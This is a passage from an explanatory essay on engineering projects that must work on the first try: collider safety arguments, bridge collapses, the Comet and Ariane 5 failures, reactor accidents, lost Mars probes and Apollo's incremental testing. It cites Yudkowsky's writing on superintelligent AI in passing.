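Cosmic-ray collisions can reach the LHC's energy, but their products move differently, which could matter for safety. A heavy particle made by a cosmic ray at that energy typically travels within about one part in 100 million of the speed of light. If it interacts only weakly with matter, it passes through the Earth in a twenty-fifth of a second. In a collider, the two beams cancel each other's motion, so a few products could be slower than 11 kilometres a second and unable to escape the Earth's gravity. The Earth's survival shows that fast products are harmless, but not that slow ones are.

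Physicists addressed this gap by looking for places where the products of natural collisions would have come to a stop. For strangelets, the RHIC review pointed to the survival of the Moon, which has no atmosphere, so cosmic-ray iron nuclei strike the iron in its soil directly. The comparison is imperfect because iron nuclei are smaller than the gold nuclei used at RHIC, and a fast strangelet might break up in the lunar soil before it could do harm. Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz (1999) therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space, where some of the products would be slow. Any dangerous strangelets would drift into stars and make them explode, and astronomers see too few exploding stars for this to be common.

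Black holes required a separate argument. Under Einstein's theory of gravity alone, making one would take about 10¹⁵ times the energy the LHC can reach. Some speculative theories with extra dimensions of space lower the required energy enough for the LHC to make one, but nearly all physicists expect such a tiny black hole to evaporate at once. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano (2008) asked what would happen if it did not. Matter would slow an electrically charged black hole, so the Earth would already have stopped any that cosmic rays made. An uncharged one would pass through the Earth, but a white dwarf would stop it. White dwarfs are burnt-out stars with about the mass of the Sun and the size of the Earth. They are more than 300,000 times as dense as the Earth, and their gravity can hold anything slower than about 6,500 kilometres a second.

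Giddings and Mangano divided the theories into two groups. In the first, a black hole trapped in the Earth would grow so slowly that the Sun would die before it did noticeable damage. In the second, it would grow faster, but then black holes from cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. The argument holds whichever theory is right, because any black hole able to threaten the Earth soon would destroy these stars even faster. However, Giddings and Mangano had to be sure that cosmic rays reach the stars at full energy. Strong magnetic fields could prevent this, so they chose white dwarfs with weak ones. For neutron stars, which are denser but usually very magnetic, they considered black holes made in a companion star. Like the planets in Tegmark and Bostrom's argument, these stars provide evidence free of observer bias.

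### How small a risk is small enough

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, first circulated in 2000, the physicist Adrian Kent had already objected to how the two groups' RHIC papers used the limits they derived from astronomy. Dar and colleagues put the chance of a strangelet catastrophe below 2 in 100 million and presented this as reassuring. Kent multiplied it by the 6 billion people then alive and got an expected toll of up to 120 deaths. The most cautious limit in the Brookhaven review, equivalent to a chance of 1 in 100,000, allowed up to 60,000 expected deaths. No laboratory would get permission for an experiment that it expected to kill 120 people. By the same arithmetic, the limit that Buck attributes to Compton would have allowed about 7,000 expected deaths, given the world's population in 1945.

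Kent compared these limits with the rules that protect the public from radiation. He argued that, to be consistent with those rules, the chance of catastrophe should be no higher than about 1 in 10¹⁵ a year, even if future generations are given no value. Counting them would make the standard far stricter.

Jaffe and colleagues conceded part of this. In their first version, they had suggested that the astronomical limits alone were reassuring enough. In the revised version, they did not try to decide what level of risk is acceptable and rested the case on the theoretical arguments, which Kent had recognised as separate. A defender of the limits can also reply that 120 is an upper bound on the expected deaths. The available observations determine how low an astronomical limit can be set, and the true risk may be zero.

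Tegmark and Bostrom's later limit for accelerators, one in a trillion a year, is much lower but still a thousand times Kent's standard. If Kent's standard is right, counting stars and planets cannot meet it, and the remaining assurance has to come from theory. That assurance is strong for strangelets and black holes, because several separate pieces of physics would all have to be wrong. But it depends on judgement about how sound those pieces are, and neither group could measure that to one part in 10¹⁵.

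### Why three cases do not give an error rate

The atmosphere calculation held up because the physicists could exaggerate every danger and still get a safe answer. The collider reviews relied less on theory because cosmic rays had already produced similar collisions in nature, though they still needed theory to account for the difference in speed between the products of the two kinds of collision. The designers of Bravo had neither a safety margin of this kind nor a natural precedent. Calculations for a first critical try deserve more trust when they have one or the other.

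We cannot reliably estimate how often physicists get such calculations wrong from one error in three cases. Even if someone had drawn the cases at random from a large number of similar ones, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the error rate would run from about 1 per cent to 91 per cent. They were instead chosen because they are famous, Bravo because the prediction failed and the other two because failure would have ended the world. The list omits the many calculations that were right about something unremarkable. It also could not include a calculation whose error destroyed the whole planet, since nobody would be left to record it.

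The cases also differ too much to average. Bravo's wrong yield prediction does not count as a failed proof of safety in the way that an ignited atmosphere would have. A fair sample would have to be chosen without regard to how the cases turned out. The United States carried out 67 nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958, and a historian with access to the records could compare the predicted and actual yield of each. This would give a real error rate for predicting the yields of new bombs, but little evidence of how often physicists overlook a way of destroying the world.

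## What accident records show about learning from failure

Bridge builders have a much longer record of failure than bomb designers or collider physicists, and after nearly every failure people have been able to investigate and build again. In 1977 Paul Sibly and his doctoral supervisor, A. C. Walker, published a study of that record. They examined 143 accidents, according to Engineers Ireland's *The 30 year failure cycle*, and noticed that several famous collapses had a similar history. In each case, engineers had built one type of bridge successfully for years and kept extending the design until an effect that had been negligible in earlier bridges caused a collapse.

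| Bridge | Type | What was unusual about it |
|---|---|---|
| Dee, England, 1847 | Cast-iron girders with wrought-iron ties | Longest of its type, at almost 100 feet |
| Tay, Scotland, 1879 | Iron truss | Weak bracing and too small an allowance for wind |
| Quebec, Canada, 1907 | Steel cantilever | Longest of its type, at 1,800 feet |
| Tacoma Narrows, United States, 1940 | Suspension | Very narrow and shallow for its length |
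| Milford Haven, Wales, 1970 | Steel box girder | A relatively new type, which collapsed during construction |

In American Scientist (2004), the engineer and historian Henry Petroski quotes Sibly and Walker's explanation of why the bridges fell. The designers had made them as strong as accepted methods required, but they failed because of "the unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour", which those methods did not cover. Over the years, engineers had forgotten what the methods assumed and where they stopped being valid. The inspector who approved the Dee Bridge in 1846 disliked its type of girder, but virtually admitted that he had approved it because so many similar bridges seemed to be working.

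The five cases do not fit this account equally well, because poor management can bring down a bridge without any new physics. None of the Tay Bridge's spans was longer than engineers were used to, and the head of the inquiry called the bridge badly designed, badly built and badly maintained. The Quebec Bridge's span was only 5 per cent longer than those of the previous record holder, which Griggs gives as 1,710 feet in *Quebec Bridge, The First Failure, 1907*. But its engineers had lengthened the planned span from 1,600 to 1,800 feet without properly recalculating the weight, and the consultant in charge never visited the site.

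### Tacoma Narrows

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State is a clear example of a neglected effect becoming decisive. It opened in July 1940 with a main span of 2,800 feet, the third longest in the world, but its deck was only 39 feet wide. The span was 72 times the width, compared with 47 times for the Golden Gate Bridge.

Designers of the time treated wind as a steady sideways push. The bridge could have withstood that push from a much stronger wind than the 42-mile-an-hour wind that destroyed it on 7 November. But the designers left out the effect of the deck's own movement. As a deck twists, it meets the wind at a changing angle, which changes the force of the air on it. Above a certain wind speed, this force adds more energy to each twist than friction in the structure removes.

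Suppose friction shrinks each twist by 3 per cent. If the wind enlarges it by 2 per cent, any movement started by a gust dies away. If a slightly faster wind enlarges it by 4 per cent, each twist is about 1 per cent larger than the last, and the movement doubles in about 70 twists. The bridge twisted about twelve times a minute, so that would take less than six minutes. As in a nuclear chain reaction, there is a threshold, so a deck that is steady in one wind may be destroyed by a slightly faster one.

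Most earlier suspension bridges had decks so wide and heavy that they were unlikely to meet a wind strong enough to destabilize them. During the 1930s designers made decks narrower and shallower, partly because bridges in remote places needed only two lanes. Wind had already wrecked several suspension bridges in the early nineteenth century. The engineer John Roebling studied those failures and added diagonal cables to steady his own bridges, but later designers considered the cables redundant.

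Before the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed, several other new bridges had moved unexpectedly in the late 1930s. Engineers added cables to steady them but disagreed about where the cables should attach, because nobody fully understood the movement. The Tacoma deck had rolled up and down in waves from the beginning, but the twisting that destroyed it began only on its last morning, so even people who had watched the bridge for months had not seen it twist before.

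The collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in 1940 killed nobody, and engineers learned from it. They began testing model decks in wind tunnels, and the replacement bridge had a wider, deeper deck. In 1998 Japan opened the Akashi Kaikyo Bridge, a suspension bridge with a main span more than twice as long as the one that fell.

### The Comet and Ariane 5

Wind-tunnel tests helped because they reproduced the effect designers had missed. De Havilland also thoroughly tested the Comet, the first jet airliner, but one of its tests hid the problem.

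The Comet flew above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners. Its cabin pressure was 8¼ pounds per square inch higher than the pressure outside, a difference about 50 per cent greater than usual. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), the designers knew they were going beyond previous experience and decided to test every part of the cabin structure. They tested sections at twice the working pressure, and both they and the British authorities believed that a cabin that survived this would not fail in service from metal fatigue, the growth of cracks under repeated loads.

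In 1953 the company checked this belief by pressurising a test section repeatedly. The section lasted about 18,000 cycles, well beyond the 10,000 that Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* gives as the aircraft's intended life. But the company had already pressurised the same section about 30 times to between one and two times the working pressure, which had made it more resistant to fatigue.

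1. Stress concentrates at the corners of windows. Under the extra pressure, the metal there stretched permanently.
2. When the testers released the pressure, the surrounding metal sprang back and squeezed the stretched corners.
3. In later cycles, the pressure had to overcome this squeeze before it could pull the corners apart, so the peak tension was lower than in an ordinary Comet.

Small changes in stress have a large effect on fatigue life. If a part's life varies inversely with the fifth power of the stress, for example, reducing the stress by 30 per cent makes the part last about six times as long.

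In January 1954 a Comet that had made 1,290 pressurised flights broke up near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. Engineers modified the remaining aircraft to deal with every cause they could think of, but the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* notes that they did not consider fatigue of the fuselage. Flights resumed on 23 March, and a second Comet broke up on 8 April, killing 21. Investigators then put a complete Comet in a water tank and pressurised it repeatedly. It failed after 3,060 cycles, including its earlier flights, about a sixth as many as the test section had lasted.

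Nobody learned enough from the first crash in time to prevent the second. Investigators found the cause because the navy recovered much of the Elba wreckage and because they had another Comet that they could test until it broke. A manufacturer with only one aircraft could not have run that test.

Ariane 5, a European rocket, failed on its first flight on 4 June 1996 because of software that had worked on its predecessor, Ariane 4. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the failure to a program that aligned the navigation unit before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. On Ariane 4 this allowed a quick restart if the countdown stopped at the last moment, but on Ariane 5 it had no purpose. The program calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it to a format that cannot hold values above 32,767. Ariane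 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, so about 37 seconds into the flight the number became too large for the format.

The navigation unit shut down in response to the error. Its backup, which ran the same software, had shut down a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then processed an error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket veered, began to break up and self-destructed.

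Engineers had identified seven variables that might cause such an error. They protected four and left three unprotected, including the one that caused the failure, because they believed that these were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against Ariane 5's trajectory, which the partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification. A ground test with simulated flight signals would have exposed the fault. The Ariane engineers had all the information they needed, unlike the designers of the Tacoma Narrows bridge, who lacked a theory of the effect that destroyed it.

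### Stretched designs that worked

Investigators study things that fail, so a list of accidents cannot show how often extending a design beyond what has been built before leads to one. Such a list leaves out successes like the George Washington Bridge in New York, which nearly doubled the record for a suspended span in 1931, from 1,850 to 3,500 feet, and is still standing. Sibly and Walker's study describes five bridge collapses but does not give the number of times engineers extended a design. If they had done so 50 times, the failure rate would be 10 per cent. If they had done so 5,000 times, it would be 0.1 per cent.

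Their suggestion that major collapses occur about every 30 years is weaker still, because it is easy to find five accidents at roughly that interval among 143. In the 1990s Petroski used the pattern to suggest that a cable-stayed bridge, a type whose spans were growing quickly, might fail around 2000. He acknowledges in American Scientist that no completed cable-stayed bridge had failed catastrophically by 2004, and proposes instead that footbridges continued the pattern. London's Millennium Bridge closed three days after it opened in June 2000 because it swayed under the crowd, and a new footbridge in Paris had closed for the same reason the year before.

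The mechanism behind the London footbridge's sway resembles the one at Tacoma Narrows. People push slightly sideways as they walk, and when a deck starts to sway they fall into step to keep their balance, which makes it sway more. But nobody was hurt, and the London bridge reopened in 2002 after engineers fixed it. If a swaying footbridge counts as the predicted disaster, the prediction would be hard to disprove.

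People hide some failures, which keeps them out of the record. Designers rapidly adopted steel box girders for bridges during the 1960s, as Firth explains in *Learning from history*. In 1970 one such bridge collapsed at Milford Haven, killing four people, and a similar one, the West Gate in Melbourne, fell later that year and killed 35. Another collapsed at Zeulenroda in East Germany in 1973, killing four. The government kept that collapse secret. Engineers Ireland's *West Gate Bridge collapse* reports that it came to light only after the Berlin Wall fell, so engineers elsewhere could not learn from it for more than 16 years.

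### Why airliners are so reliable

Critical systems on an airliner should fail less than once in a billion hours, which nobody can demonstrate by testing beforehand. Yet airliners appear to meet this standard. John Downer, who studies technological risk at the University of Bristol, tries to explain how in *Rational Accidents* and in an earlier article, *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017).

Downer argues that regulators mostly judge a new airliner by the record of its predecessors, although their paperwork presents the result as a prediction from tests. They can do this because airlines fly thousands of nearly identical aircraft for many hours a day, so even very rare faults eventually appear. Manufacturers also change the basic design slowly. They adopted computerised flight controls and composite materials only after air forces had used them for decades, even though both were expected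 to save weight and fuel. Investigators work out the causes of crashes in great detail, sometimes after years of searching the ocean floor. Because designs change so little, what they learn still applies to the next aircraft. Downer cites a calculation that a person who took one random flight a day would need 19,000 years to face better-than-even odds of dying in a crash.

Downer tests this explanation on Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which departed from the usual design in almost every respect. Only 14 entered service. They made about 50,000 flights between 1976 and 2003, and one crashed. Downer concludes that Concorde was about ten times less reliable than conventional airliners. The record suggests that it was less safe, but one crash is too few to show by how much. Even an airliner that averages one crash per million flights would have about a 5 per cent chance of crashing at least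 once in 50,000.

A good safety record also takes continued work to maintain. Regulators can demand more scrutiny for a new design than for a light modification, but Downer, in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, points out that they can never define exactly what counts as light. Boeing presented the 737 MAX as an update of an aircraft that had flown since the 1960s, but it included new software that could push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor. One crashed in October 2018, the fleet kept flying, and another crashed in March 2019. As with the Comet, the second crash came before the manufacturer had corrected the cause of the first.

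### Predicted and observed reactor accidents

Nuclear reactors lack most of these advantages. About 400 reactors of several types were producing power in 2011. Builders adapt even reactors of the same model to local conditions, such as the risk of floods or earthquakes. Downer estimates that even if all these reactors had run without an accident since the start of the nuclear age, their combined record would be about ten times too short to demonstrate the reliability that American regulators require.

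Reactor manufacturers predict accident rates much lower than the historical rate. *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, by the campaign group WISE International, quotes the physicist M. V. Ramana on two recent designs, whose makers predict one case of core damage per 1.6 million and 2 million reactor-years (years of operation by one reactor), respectively. At the first rate, 400 reactors would have one such accident about every 4,000 years. Downer cites Ramana's estimate that the historical rate is one serious meltdown per 3,000 reactor-years, or one every seven and a half years for 400 reactors. Downer also cites another estimate, which ranges from one in 1,300 to one in 3,600 reactor-years.

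This comparison is unfair to the new designs, because old reactors had the accidents. A fairer comparison uses a prediction from the same period. The American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. The world had accumulated almost 15,000 reactor-years by 2011, so at that rate people should have expected about 0.75 core melts. How surprising the actual number is depends on how one counts:

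| What counts as an accident | Number | Chance of at least this many at the 1975 rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each reactor that melted at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima | 5 | 0.1% |
| The same, with Fukushima's three reactors as one accident | 3 | 4% |
| The same, without Chernobyl, whose design the study did not cover | 2 | 17% |

The first row's count overstates the evidence, because a single tsunami disabled all three reactors at Fukushima. The last row's count is consistent with the 1975 estimate, but whichever count is used, there are far too few accidents to test a prediction of one in a million.

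The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, objects to pooling accidents in this way because doing so assumes that all plants have the same design and operate under the same conditions. The agency argues that a plant's risk depends on its details, and that owners have made major safety improvements in response to both real and hypothetical accidents. Downer replies that if an accident at one plant reveals little about other plants, years without accidents there also reveal little about them. Estimates for new reactors must then depend mainly on calculation, and the analysts may have overlooked something.

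### Precursors to reactor accidents

Reactor meltdowns are rare, but smaller faults are common. American regulators have analysed these faults systematically since 1979, partly by estimating how likely each one was to lead to core damage. Suppose 1,000 reactor-years produce 20 incidents, each with a one in a thousand chance of ending in core damage. Together they count as 0.02 of a core-damage accident, so analysts can estimate a rate of one per 50,000 reactor-years without waiting for a meltdown. But the one in a thousand figure comes from a model of the plant, and if the model omits an important mechanism, analysts may rate a serious warning as trivial.

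Learning from a failure also requires warning others who run similar equipment. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, and they noticed the valve in time. Eighteen months later, the same type of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. The operators made the same mistake, and the core partly melted. Engineers had written memos about the first incident, but nobody had warned the Three Mile Island operators.

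There were more warnings before Chernobyl. The main account is INSAG-7, *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisory group. The reactor was an RBMK, a water-cooled Soviet type. Control rods slow the chain reaction by absorbing neutrons, but each of the RBMK's main rods had graphite attached below its absorbing section, and graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water. When operators had fully withdrawn a rod, the graphite hung in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod began its full descent, which took 18 seconds, the graphite displaced this water, and the reaction in the lower part of the core could speed up before it slowed down.

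In November 1975 an accident at the Leningrad plant destroyed a fuel channel in an RBMK and released radioactivity. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect. A government commission understood that the reactor's design was responsible, and in 1976 it passed on a proposal for a faster emergency shutdown system. Staff at other plants never learned the real cause. They did get a new rule, described by a former Chernobyl operator in Nuclear Engineering International, to shut the reactor down if the control rods still in the core amounted to fewer than 15. Staff at Chernobyl thought the rule was meant to help them keep the power evenly distributed. They did not know that with fewer rods in the core, steam bubbles in the cooling water would speed up the reaction much more.

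In late 1983 engineers measured the effect of the graphite while starting up two new reactors, one at Ignalina in Lithuania and the other Unit 4 at Chernobyl. In February 1984 the institute that designed the RBMK described the results in a letter to several organisations and plants, and to the director of Chernobyl. Forgotten Chernobyl has published a translation. Reactivity measures how fast a chain reaction tends to grow, and the largest increase was 3 per cent of the amount at which a reaction no longer depends on delayed neutrons and runs out of control. According to the letter, the effect had never appeared when operators dropped all the rods together, because some were always partly inserted and slowed the reaction from the start.

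The letter called this "a known phenomenon" and proposed several remedies. One was to bar operators from fully withdrawing more than 150 rods. According to a Soviet commission whose findings INSAG-7 reproduces, even this limit would have allowed a margin of only three to five rods, well below the required 15. Nobody imposed the limit. INSAG-7 reports a widespread view that the dangerous conditions would never arise.

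On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl's Unit 4 had withdrawn nearly all the control rods during a test at unusually low power. When they inserted the rods to shut the reactor down, the power surged and destroyed it. INSAG-7 describes the effect of the graphite on the rods as probably decisive, but accepts that the cause of the initial surge is not known for certain. Less than six weeks later, Soviet officials announced changes that included preventing rods from being fully withdrawn from the core. Engineers later installed an emergency system that could act in 2.5 seconds.

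People had survived the graphite effect and understood its cause more than two years before the Chernobyl explosion. They still underestimated it because their measurements came from reactors in a safer state. The RBMK's years of operation also made the danger seem remote. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky describes the reactor as a design that "almost worked".

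### What people learn from near misses

In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz examined how organisations learn from rare events. Organisations can study a single event in more detail and from more points of view. They can also treat things that almost happened as if they had, and work through imagined histories, as in war games or accident simulations. An airline has almost no collisions to learn from, but it gets a good deal of data by also counting the times aircraft pass too close together.

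A near miss supports two opposite conclusions. When a pilot swerves in time to avoid a collision, the event is evidence both that collisions are a danger and that pilots can avoid them. March and his colleagues found no general rule for deciding which lesson to draw. The RBMK's designers faced this ambiguity in 1984. Their measurements showed that a descending rod could speed up the reaction, but their experience of dropping all the rods together suggested that this effect didn't matter. They gave more weight to the experience, which came from conditions unlike those of the accident.

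Aviation has handled the problem of passing on warnings better, though only after a disaster. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. In 1976 the American government set up a confidential reporting service, run by NASA, so that pilots could describe their mistakes without the aviation regulator learning who they were.

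### Permitting trials or preventing errors

Governments often have to decide whether to allow a technology before it has any record of accidents or near misses. Aaron Wildavsky extended his defence of trial and error in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued that banning a technology also harms people, because they lose the protection that an untried medicine or machine would have given them. He also argued that societies that keep experimenting become richer and more capable, which helps them cope with dangers that nobody predicted. He accepted that prevention makes sense where people know the danger and what to do about it.

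In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that people cannot foresee a technology's harmful effects while it is new and easy to change. By the time those effects are clear, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. He advised choosing technologies whose mistakes show up quickly and cost little to correct, and avoiding large, inflexible projects that take many years to build.

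The RBMK reactor fits this dilemma only partly. About a dozen were running or starting up by the end of 1983, and replacing them would have been very expensive. But the first safety measures were announced within weeks of the accident, and some only changed how operators used the control rods. Officials had known enough to act earlier and could have afforded to, so better foresight or a more flexible technology would not necessarily have prevented the accident.

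In *Averting Catastrophe* (1986), Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse asked why the United States had so far avoided the disasters that people feared from toxic chemicals, nuclear power and genetic engineering. They concluded that regulators had taken a middle course between waiting for serious errors and trying to predict everything. The regulators had begun with strong precautions, deliberately tested the most worrying risks, and adjusted the rules as evidence came in.

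Genetic engineering is their most encouraging case. In 1974 biologists paused some experiments that combined genes from different species. Two years later the US government issued rules requiring secure laboratories and, for riskier work, weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them. Researchers then tried to create the kind of dangerous organism critics feared, and the government relaxed the rules when the results were reassuring.

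Morone and Woodhouse asked why precautions had worked, which they could do only because no catastrophe had happened. Their cases therefore have the reverse of the bridge study's selection problem. Their strategy also depends on initial precautions that work even when people are wrong about the danger. A sealed laboratory can contain a microbe even if the experimenters have misunderstood its genes. But the enclosure around an RBMK's core could withstand the steam from only two fuel channels bursting at once, because its designers had disregarded anything worse. At Chernobyl more channels burst, and the steam lifted the reactor's 2,000-tonne cover.

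## Spacecraft, untested weapons and other one-attempt projects

A planetary probe operates outside any sealed laboratory, and its builders rarely have a second copy they can test until it breaks. After launch, they can reach it only by radio. Some probes have failed on their single attempt and others have worked almost perfectly, so we can compare them to look for what replaced trial and error in the successful projects.

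### Viking 1

The Viking 1 lander touched down on Mars on 20 July 1976. NASA expected it to work for 90 days, but it was still sending pictures and weather readings six years later. Mudgway (1983), in *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission to Mars*, recorded the lander's last months for the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which ran the mission.

By 1982 three of the lander's four batteries were losing capacity, and one of its two radio receivers had failed. The other could receive commands only through a steerable antenna, which a stored program kept pointed at Earth. In January 1982 the engineers prepared for the loss of this receiver too by giving the lander a program that would start transmissions automatically if about eight weeks passed without a command. But those transmissions would use the same antenna, so the program would be of little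 use if the antenna pointed the wrong way.

1. In August 1982 battery experts reviewed the problem, and the project adopted a new way of charging. One change was to discharge the batteries to a set voltage instead of for a set time.
2. On 19 November a station in Australia sent the new instructions. They overwrote the part of the lander's memory that held the numbers for pointing the antenna.
3. The lander's next transmission never came. The engineers assumed that low voltage had tripped a switch and sent commands to close it.
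4. By 26 November they had found the real mistake. The lander was steering its antenna by battery settings.
5. They used an old simulation to work out where those settings would point the antenna, and transmitted at high power in the hope that some of the signal would get in from the side. In early December they also left out a required sequence of 256 bits, which made several days' commands useless.
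6. In February 1983 they used new software to repeat long sets of commands for hours at a time. They heard nothing, and the mission ended in March.

In April, JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983) announced that engineers would listen again on 5 May in case the lander could still transmit on its own, but it never did.

Yudkowsky tells this story in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* as an example of an error that destroyed the means of correcting errors. JPL's record supports that point but differs on two details. He dates the update to 11 November, which NASA's *25 Years of Continuous Robotic Mars Exploration* gives as the day the lander stopped working. He also says the antenna was pointing at the Viking orbiter, but controllers had switched the orbiter off in August 1980, and the lander was communicating directly with Earth.

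The record adds to his account that the lander could receive commands without the steerable antenna until its first receiver failed, so a similar mistake in 1976 would probably have been easier to correct. Sending an update had become a critical try for the mission because other parts had worn out, but nobody seems to have treated it as one.

### Mars Observer

NASA launched Mars Observer in September 1992 to study the planet from orbit. On 21 August 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit, the probe had to pressurise its propellant tanks by firing small explosive charges to open valves and let in helium. Engineers worried that the shock might damage the transmitter's amplifier tubes if they were running, so they had the probe turn its transmitter off first. They expected the silence to last about 14 minutes, but they never heard from the probe again.

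The investigators had no wreckage and no data from the moment of failure. NASA's *Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board Report* (1993) describes how they examined 59 possible failures and eliminated those that could not explain a sudden and lasting silence. They considered this sequence the most probable:

1. The probe carried a fuel and an oxidiser that ignite on contact. During the eleven-month flight, a gram or two of oxidiser seeped the wrong way through two valves and condensed in cold pipes.
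2. When the helium valves opened, the gas pushed this oxidiser into a pipe that contained fuel.
3. The mixture burned and burst the pipe's thin titanium wall.
4. Escaping helium set the probe spinning, perhaps at 30 to 50 degrees a second. It could no longer keep an antenna pointed at Earth or its solar panels at the Sun.

The board said it could not prove this and left open three other possible causes: a faulty pressure regulator, an explosive charge that shot out of its valve, and a short circuit. Yudkowsky and NASA's history of Mars exploration say that the leaked propellants exploded when the engine fired for a course correction, but the board placed the failure during pressurisation, 68 hours before the engine was due to fire.

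Yudkowsky argues correctly that testing the whole probe in a vacuum chamber would not have reproduced eleven months of leakage in zero gravity, but engineers could have learned a good deal from a smaller test. After the loss, JPL tested valves identical to the probe's for no more than about 300 hours and found enough leakage to predict one to two grams over the whole flight. A rough calculation then showed that a few tenths of a gram in the fuel line would be dangerous. Mixing experiments were less conclusive. Most produced no pressure surge, though one with four grams of oxidiser produced a violent one, and none reproduced weightlessness.

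Nobody had run the valve test beforehand because the design came from satellites in Earth orbit, whose pipes are warm and regularly flushed out. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reports that the original plan was to pressurise the tanks five days after launch, which would have given the oxidiser less than a week to leak. Changing the date took the design into a new regime because the wait was longer, much as a longer span did for some bridges.

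The board criticised NASA for relying too heavily on the record of the earlier satellites. It also thought the probe should have kept transmitting during such a critical step. The engineers had turned the transmitter off to protect it, which made a failure much harder to learn from. JPL's *Potential Causes of the Loss of Mars Observer Identified* also notes the difficulty of finding the cause.

### The record at Mars

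After losing a probe, a space agency can study the failure and build another. The missions that NASA describes in its history give a rough picture of how well this has worked:

| Launched | Attempts | At least partly successful |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 12 | 3 |
| 1970s | 11 | 9 |
| 1988–1999 | 9 | 3 |
| 2000s | 6 | 6 |
| 2010–2020 | 9 | 8 |

This counts each launch once and ignores the loss of small landers that travelled with a successful orbiter. NASA's total for the period up to 1996 is 12 successes in 26 attempts, although its descriptions add up to 13 in 27. A stricter definition of success gives a lower rate. Astronomy's *Mars missions* (2016) found that fewer than half of 42 missions had reached their objective and returned significant data.

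Experience did not steadily improve the record. In the 1990s NASA tried to fly more missions for less money, under the slogan "Faster, Better, Cheaper". It lost Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999 through a mix-up between metric and English units, and Mars Polar Lander ten weeks later. Six years earlier, the Mars Observer board had warned against silence at critical moments, but the lander sent no data during its descent, and investigators again had to infer the cause. A NASA board then drew recommendations from these failures, older ones and some successes.

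Fourteen of the next fifteen launches at least partly succeeded. Some of the improvement came directly from the losses. After losing Mars Polar Lander, NASA put a lander with a similar design into storage. Engineers later built the 2007 Phoenix lander around it and searched it for the same weaknesses. Europe's Schiaparelli lander crashed in 2016, but it had already sent back data from its descent that let investigators reconstruct what went wrong.

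Agencies can also repeat old mistakes. NASA replaced Mars Observer with Mars Global Surveyor, which carried several of the same instruments and worked in orbit for more than nine years. In 2006 controllers sent it an update that wrote data to the wrong place in its memory. A NASA review in 2007 found that the error had disabled a limit on the movement of its solar panels and corrupted the settings for pointing its antenna. A battery overheated, and NASA lost contact with the probe 24 years after losing contact with Viking 1.

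### Apollo

Joe Carlsmith gives the moon landing as his example of a feat that people got right on the first try. The landing on 20 July 1969 was the first attempt, but NASA had already rehearsed most of the flight. George Low, who managed the Apollo spacecraft programme, writes in his essay in the NASA collection *What Made Apollo a Success?* that each flight was to add as much new experience as possible without exceeding what the equipment and people could absorb. Very small steps would have meant more flights, each with its own danger.

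| Flight | Main new step | Faults in the spacecraft |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 7 | Crew in the main spacecraft, in Earth orbit | 22 |
| Apollo 8 | The same spacecraft in lunar orbit | 8 |
| Apollo 9 | Crew in the lunar lander, in Earth orbit | 26 |
| Apollo 10 | Both craft at the Moon, without landing | 38 |
| Apollo 11 | Descent, landing, moonwalk and ascent | 22 |

None of these faults stopped a flight from meeting its objectives, but engineers had to deal with every one before the next launch, usually within about six weeks. On Apollo 10 the temperature of a fuel cell, which generated electricity, began to swing up and down. The swings did no harm, but nobody could be sure they would stay small. Engineers reproduced the problem on the ground, found the combination of load and temperature that caused it, showed that the swings could not grow beyond a certain size, and wrote a procedure to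 stop them.

The first flight of the Saturn V rocket, Apollo 4, went almost perfectly. NASA still flew the second, Apollo 6, without a crew, and serious defects appeared in the rocket's engines and in the structure that joined it to the spacecraft. Astronauts on that flight would have been exposed to these defects.

Ground tests found many more faults. Components that were otherwise ready for installation failed 5 per cent of their vibration tests and 10.3 per cent of their heat tests. Low thought NASA would probably still have been waiting to land without this testing. Robotic Surveyor probes had meanwhile shown that the lunar surface would bear a lander's weight.

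Some surprises remained despite the preparation. During Apollo 11's descent, the onboard computer sounded alarms. Flight controllers, who had practised emergencies in many simulations, saw from their data that the guidance was working and told the crew to continue.

Three Apollo astronauts died in a fire during a ground test in January 1967, and the successful first landing did not prove that the spacecraft had no fatal flaws left. In April 1970, after two successful landings, an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13. The crew survived partly because the lander was still attached and they could use its engine and air.

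### The James Webb Space Telescope

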